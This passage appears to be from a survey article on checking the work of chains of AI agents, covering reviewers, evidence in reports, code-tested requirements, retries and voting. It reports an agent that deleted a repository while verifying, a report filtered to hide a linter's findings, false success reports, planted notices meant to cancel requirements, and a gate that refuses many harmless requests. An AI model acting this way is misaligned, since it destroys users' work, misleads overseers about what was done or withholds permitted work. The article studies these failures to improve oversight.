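Suppose the planner leaves the 5% limit out of the brief and later starts a checker with the same brief and access to the database. The checker confirms that no record under legal hold has changed, that the trial run came before the live run and that the log is complete. It may also notice that the worker picked the nearest match for 84 addresses. But nothing in the brief required the worker to stop, so the checker approves the work.

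Heng's argument implies that a stronger model or more checkers wouldn't help without new information. A checker that also had the user's original request could compare the 84 failures with the limit of 60 and reject the work.

### Evidence in the report

A planner can check a report more easily if each claim comes with evidence. Yang and colleagues recommend that coding agents report what their actions establish as well as what they did, and list pending checks separately. They also suggest asking whether the evidence belongs to the version of the work named in the report. In one of their cases, an agent ran a linter (a program that looks for faults in code) and filtered its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms." That line shows the linter ran, but not what it found. Nobody has yet tested whether reports written this way lead to better decisions, and automatic detectors of unfaithful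 reports still miss some claims and raise false alarms.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter scheme that requires an agent inspecting completed work to attach a source location to every claim. Software then fetches the source and checks exact values against it, such as a savings goal of $20,000. It sends claims that need interpretation to a model that receives only the claim and the cited source. In one example, the inspecting agent claimed that another agent had emailed a report. The software rejected the claim because it couldn't retrieve the cited source.

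To see what a report leaves out, the reader needs a list made before the work began, because evidence for each claim covers only what the report includes. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, tried this on tests of AI agents by committing to 30 assignments in advance and requiring a signed receipt for each. When they withheld one receipt, the software no longer confirmed that the records were complete. In the address job, the planner could save the 1,200 record numbers at the start and require an outcome for each. Comparing the log with that list would reveal that 84 records are missing, even though its 1,116 entries are all correct.

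### Reviewers that test the product

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into coding agents. The study used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work. Some designs only told the agent to check its own work. Others started a separate reviewer with a fresh context, the original task and access to the agent's working environment. The reviewer could run its own tests but couldn't change the work, and the agent made any repairs.

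The four designs with a separate reviewer raised average accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 4 to 7 on SWE-bench. They cost at most 25% more than running without an added check, partly because the reviewer was a cheap model. Telling the agent at the start to verify its work produced smaller and less consistent gains, similar to those in Cemri and colleagues' trials with ChatDev and AG2. Making the agent recheck its work at the end raised accuracy by up to 6 points, but the versions that rejected its first attempt to finish cost 48% to 76% more.

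A reviewer can help by testing a case the agent didn't think of. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the new program passed all the agent's own tests. The reviewer tried a calculation with a negative result, and the Python program wrote a minus sign, which the original program's format had no room for. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the final grading.

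Checks can also do damage. When told to verify its work, the same model deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost part of the set-up the task required. It then failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. In the address job, a checker should therefore be allowed to read the database but not edit it.

The gains varied by model, and one review design lowered GLM-5.2's accuracy on SWE-bench by 3.4 points. Giving the reviewer the agent's full trace didn't consistently help and raised the review's cost by 29% to 43%. Using four reviewers instead of one added about 3 points on Terminal-Bench and raised the total cost by a third. All the reviewers had the complete task, so the experiment doesn't measure how they would do with an incomplete brief. The reviewers' access to the working files probably mattered a lot, since the verifiers in Sourati and colleagues' experiment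 judged condensed results and approved most of the wrong ones.

It is less clear whether the reviewer should be a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The 56.7% was also the best result among several pairings, which ranged down to 44.7%.

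Even the best pair missed 43% of the planted errors. Roughly 70% of each model's findings matched no planted error, though some of these may have been real faults. An orchestrator that acts on every finding would do a lot of unnecessary work. In *Cross-Context Review*, which used the same material, a second review in the same session lowered a score combining the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, from 27.1% to 21.7%. One review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, so the fresh session made little difference by itself.

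### Testing requirements in code

A model checker has to interpret both the requirement and the work. If the orchestrator first turns each requirement into a precise condition, ordinary software can do the comparison. For the address job, the conditions could look like this:

| Requirement | Condition to test | Where the software looks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave records under legal hold untouched | No such record differs from its saved original | Database and saved originals |
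| Stop and ask if more than 5% fail to match | At most 60 failures, or the user agreed to continue before the first live change | Match results and the user's messages |
| Do a trial run before changing anything | The trial run ended before the first live change | The system's record of tool calls |
| Return a log of every change | The log lists exactly the records that changed | Log, database and saved originals |

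*Signed but Not Safe*, by Chen and colleagues, is the most direct test of this approach. Each of its artificial tasks had three settings, two binding requirements and some preferences that conflicted with them. In one task, the settings were administrator rights, a security review and a vendor's remote access. Turning on administrator rights required a security review, and a security review ruled out remote access. The team wanted the rights and the remote access without the review. One worker proposed the first two settings and another proposed the third, so neither could satisfy the requirements alone.

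Only the orchestrator read the request. When it had to quote each requirement and add a testable condition, such as "if security review = 1, then remote access = 0", software discarded any item whose quotation wasn't in the request or whose condition the software couldn't read. After another agent merged the workers' proposals into a decision, the software tested the decision against every condition. If the decision failed, the merging agent could repair it once. If it still failed, the system did not act.

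The table shows the outcomes for Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks when nobody interfered.

| Set-up | Correct decisions | Decisions that broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured brief, no check | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Structured brief, model checker | 17 | 9 | 22 |
| Quoted requirements, code check | 21 | 7 | 20 |
| Perfect requirement list, code check | 29 | 0 | 19 |

The code check prevented most of the violations, but by refusing to act rather than by producing more correct decisions. Refusing is worthwhile when a wrong decision could give someone access to a company's systems, but not when a person has to handle 20 refused requests that carried little risk.

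Chen and colleagues compared code with a checking model by giving both the same requirement list and the same 61 decisions that broke a requirement. Code caught 78.7% of them and the checking model caught 59.0%. Code also raised 12 fewer false alarms on 28 correct decisions. A stronger checking model might have narrowed the gap. The 61 decisions came from runs in which a planted notice tried to change or cancel a requirement. The other two models tested broke too few requirements for a useful comparison.

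The software check missed a fifth of the violations because the orchestrator's list of requirements was wrong. If the orchestrator omits a requirement or misstates its condition, the software tests the decision against the wrong standard, as the checker with the incomplete brief did. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list, no decision broke a requirement in any experimental condition, including the tampering tests. But signing the list did not protect against a false instruction already in the request.

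A bad list can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. With gpt-oss-20b, 11.1% of decisions broke a requirement under the code check, compared with 2.8% with a plain structured brief. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. Each difference is three tasks out of 36 and could be due to chance, but both are consistent with the software enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had recorded incorrectly. gpt-oss-20b also produced no usable list for 8 of the 36 tasks. Its share of correct decisions fell from 97% to 64%.

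Chen and colleagues then designed a stricter gate that checks the list before anyone uses it. One of its rules looks for words such as "must" or "never" in the request and blocks the request if no item on the list covers them. On the stored runs, the gate blocked 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. Of the 22 requests blocked with Qwen, only four would have led to a correct decision. Seven would have led to a violation, and 11 would have produced no decision anyway.

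The gate would probably do worse on ordinary requests, because its word lists came from the same templates as the test. For example, "Leave records under legal hold untouched" is a binding requirement, but it contains neither "must" nor "never". Many requirements also have no exact condition to test. Software can count log entries, but an orchestrator would still need a model or a person to judge whether a summary is fair to both sides of a dispute.

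### Retrying after a failed check

If a check fails, the planner can have the worker try again. Suppose a first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and every later attempt, made with the failed one still in the context, succeeds with probability $p_1$. In Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applied this to published results from the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve $1 - 0.239^3 = 98.6\%$. To match the observed 81.2%, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, $p_1$, has to be only 11.3%. Yang attributes this to failed attempts filling the context with wrong outputs and faulty reasoning, which the agent then builds on.

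This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Yang chose $p_1$ to match a single result, so the formula was bound to fit that result. The tasks that remain after a first failure are also harder on average. Two other coding agents in Yang's comparison started each attempt afresh and still fell far short of the prediction for independent attempts. One solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, against a predicted 86.7%.

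Clearing the context therefore does not guarantee success. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which gave agents 20 attempts under each condition, a fresh context changed how the attempts failed but not how often they succeeded. Leaving the failure in the context may also help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites developers who argue that an agent that can see a failed action is less likely to repeat it. KC and Budathoki similarly found that information from the previous agent helped most after a failed test.

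The best response depends on why the attempt failed. If the postal register was briefly unavailable, the worker can repeat the request. If the error message identifies an invalid value, the worker should change that value first. But if the brief omits the 5% limit, even a new attempt with a clean context will lack it, so the planner has to add the limit before trying again.

### Voting and shared errors

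The planner could also ask several checkers and follow the majority. If three checkers each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

However, voting doesn't remove an error that all three share. If none of them has seen the 5% limit, all three will vote to accept the 84 guesses.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around voting. It splits a job into small steps and has five model calls, spread across different models, carry out each step separately. Software groups the answers by meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds more calls, up to 13. A model then picks the best answer from the largest group. Patel and colleagues, who work at the AI company Lyzr,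 report that this reduces a 5% error rate to 0.11% with five votes and to 3.4 errors per million with up to 13.

These figures depend on errors being independent. The paper also gives an upper limit for errors that are correlated. If $p$ is the error rate of one voter, $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the majority's error rate with independent voters, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

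The table shows this limit for voters that are each wrong 5% of the time. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. The last column uses a correlation of 0.39 from another experiment.

| Voters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.08 | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

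The reported 0.11% is close to the result for fully independent errors. With the paper's own correlation, the upper limit for five voters is more than four times as high. Adding voters can't lower this limit below $\rho p$, which is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the formula doesn't guarantee 3.4 per million. Patel and colleagues also state that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but by their formula, even 13 voters are sure to meet the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

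The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

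The nine models were equivalent to about two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent voters. Using model families from different companies hardly helped, because the correlation between models' errors was 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within them. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this correlation further.

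Kohli's questions are often ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may reflect real disagreement about language. But on a separate test with clearer answers, the models together were also equivalent to only about two independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

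*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average correlations miss checks whose value is concentrated in a few questions, such as those where the vote is close and one more check could decide it. A check that draws on different evidence is most likely to help on those questions.

### Which check for which failure

The table lists the practices with the most relevant evidence. Several address different failures and can work together, but nobody has measured their combined effect in a chain of agents.

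| Practice | Failure it catches | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the work with the user's original request | A requirement missing from the brief | Xu and colleagues' check of each action against the request reduced reserved actions in all six set-ups | 7–19% more tokens in that test |
| Attach evidence to each claim | Unsupported or invented claims | Individual cases; the effect on readers is untested (Yang and colleagues) | Extra look-ups |
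| List every item before the work starts | Skipped items | One demonstration with 30 assignments (Zhu and Chang) | Writing the list and comparing it with the results |
| Have a separate reviewer test the product | Defects the worker overlooked | Average accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points (Zhang and colleagues) | Up to 25% more per task |
| Name one agent responsible for the whole product | Faults that no single part reveals | A large gain on one task and a small one on another (Srinivasan and colleagues) | One agent's time and wider permissions |
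| Test requirements in code | Breaches of requirements with an exact condition | Far fewer violations with Qwen3-8B, slightly more with two other models (Chen and colleagues) | About 22% more tokens with Qwen3-8B, and many refusals |
| Query the final state | Changes that never arrived, and some false success reports | Individual cases, no controlled comparison | Read access and a query for each requirement |
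| Retry | Temporary faults and bad luck | Two retries raised success from 76% to 81% (Yang) | Another full attempt each time |
| Take a vote | Mistakes that the voters don't share | Nine models were worth about two independent votes (Kohli) | One model call or more per voter |
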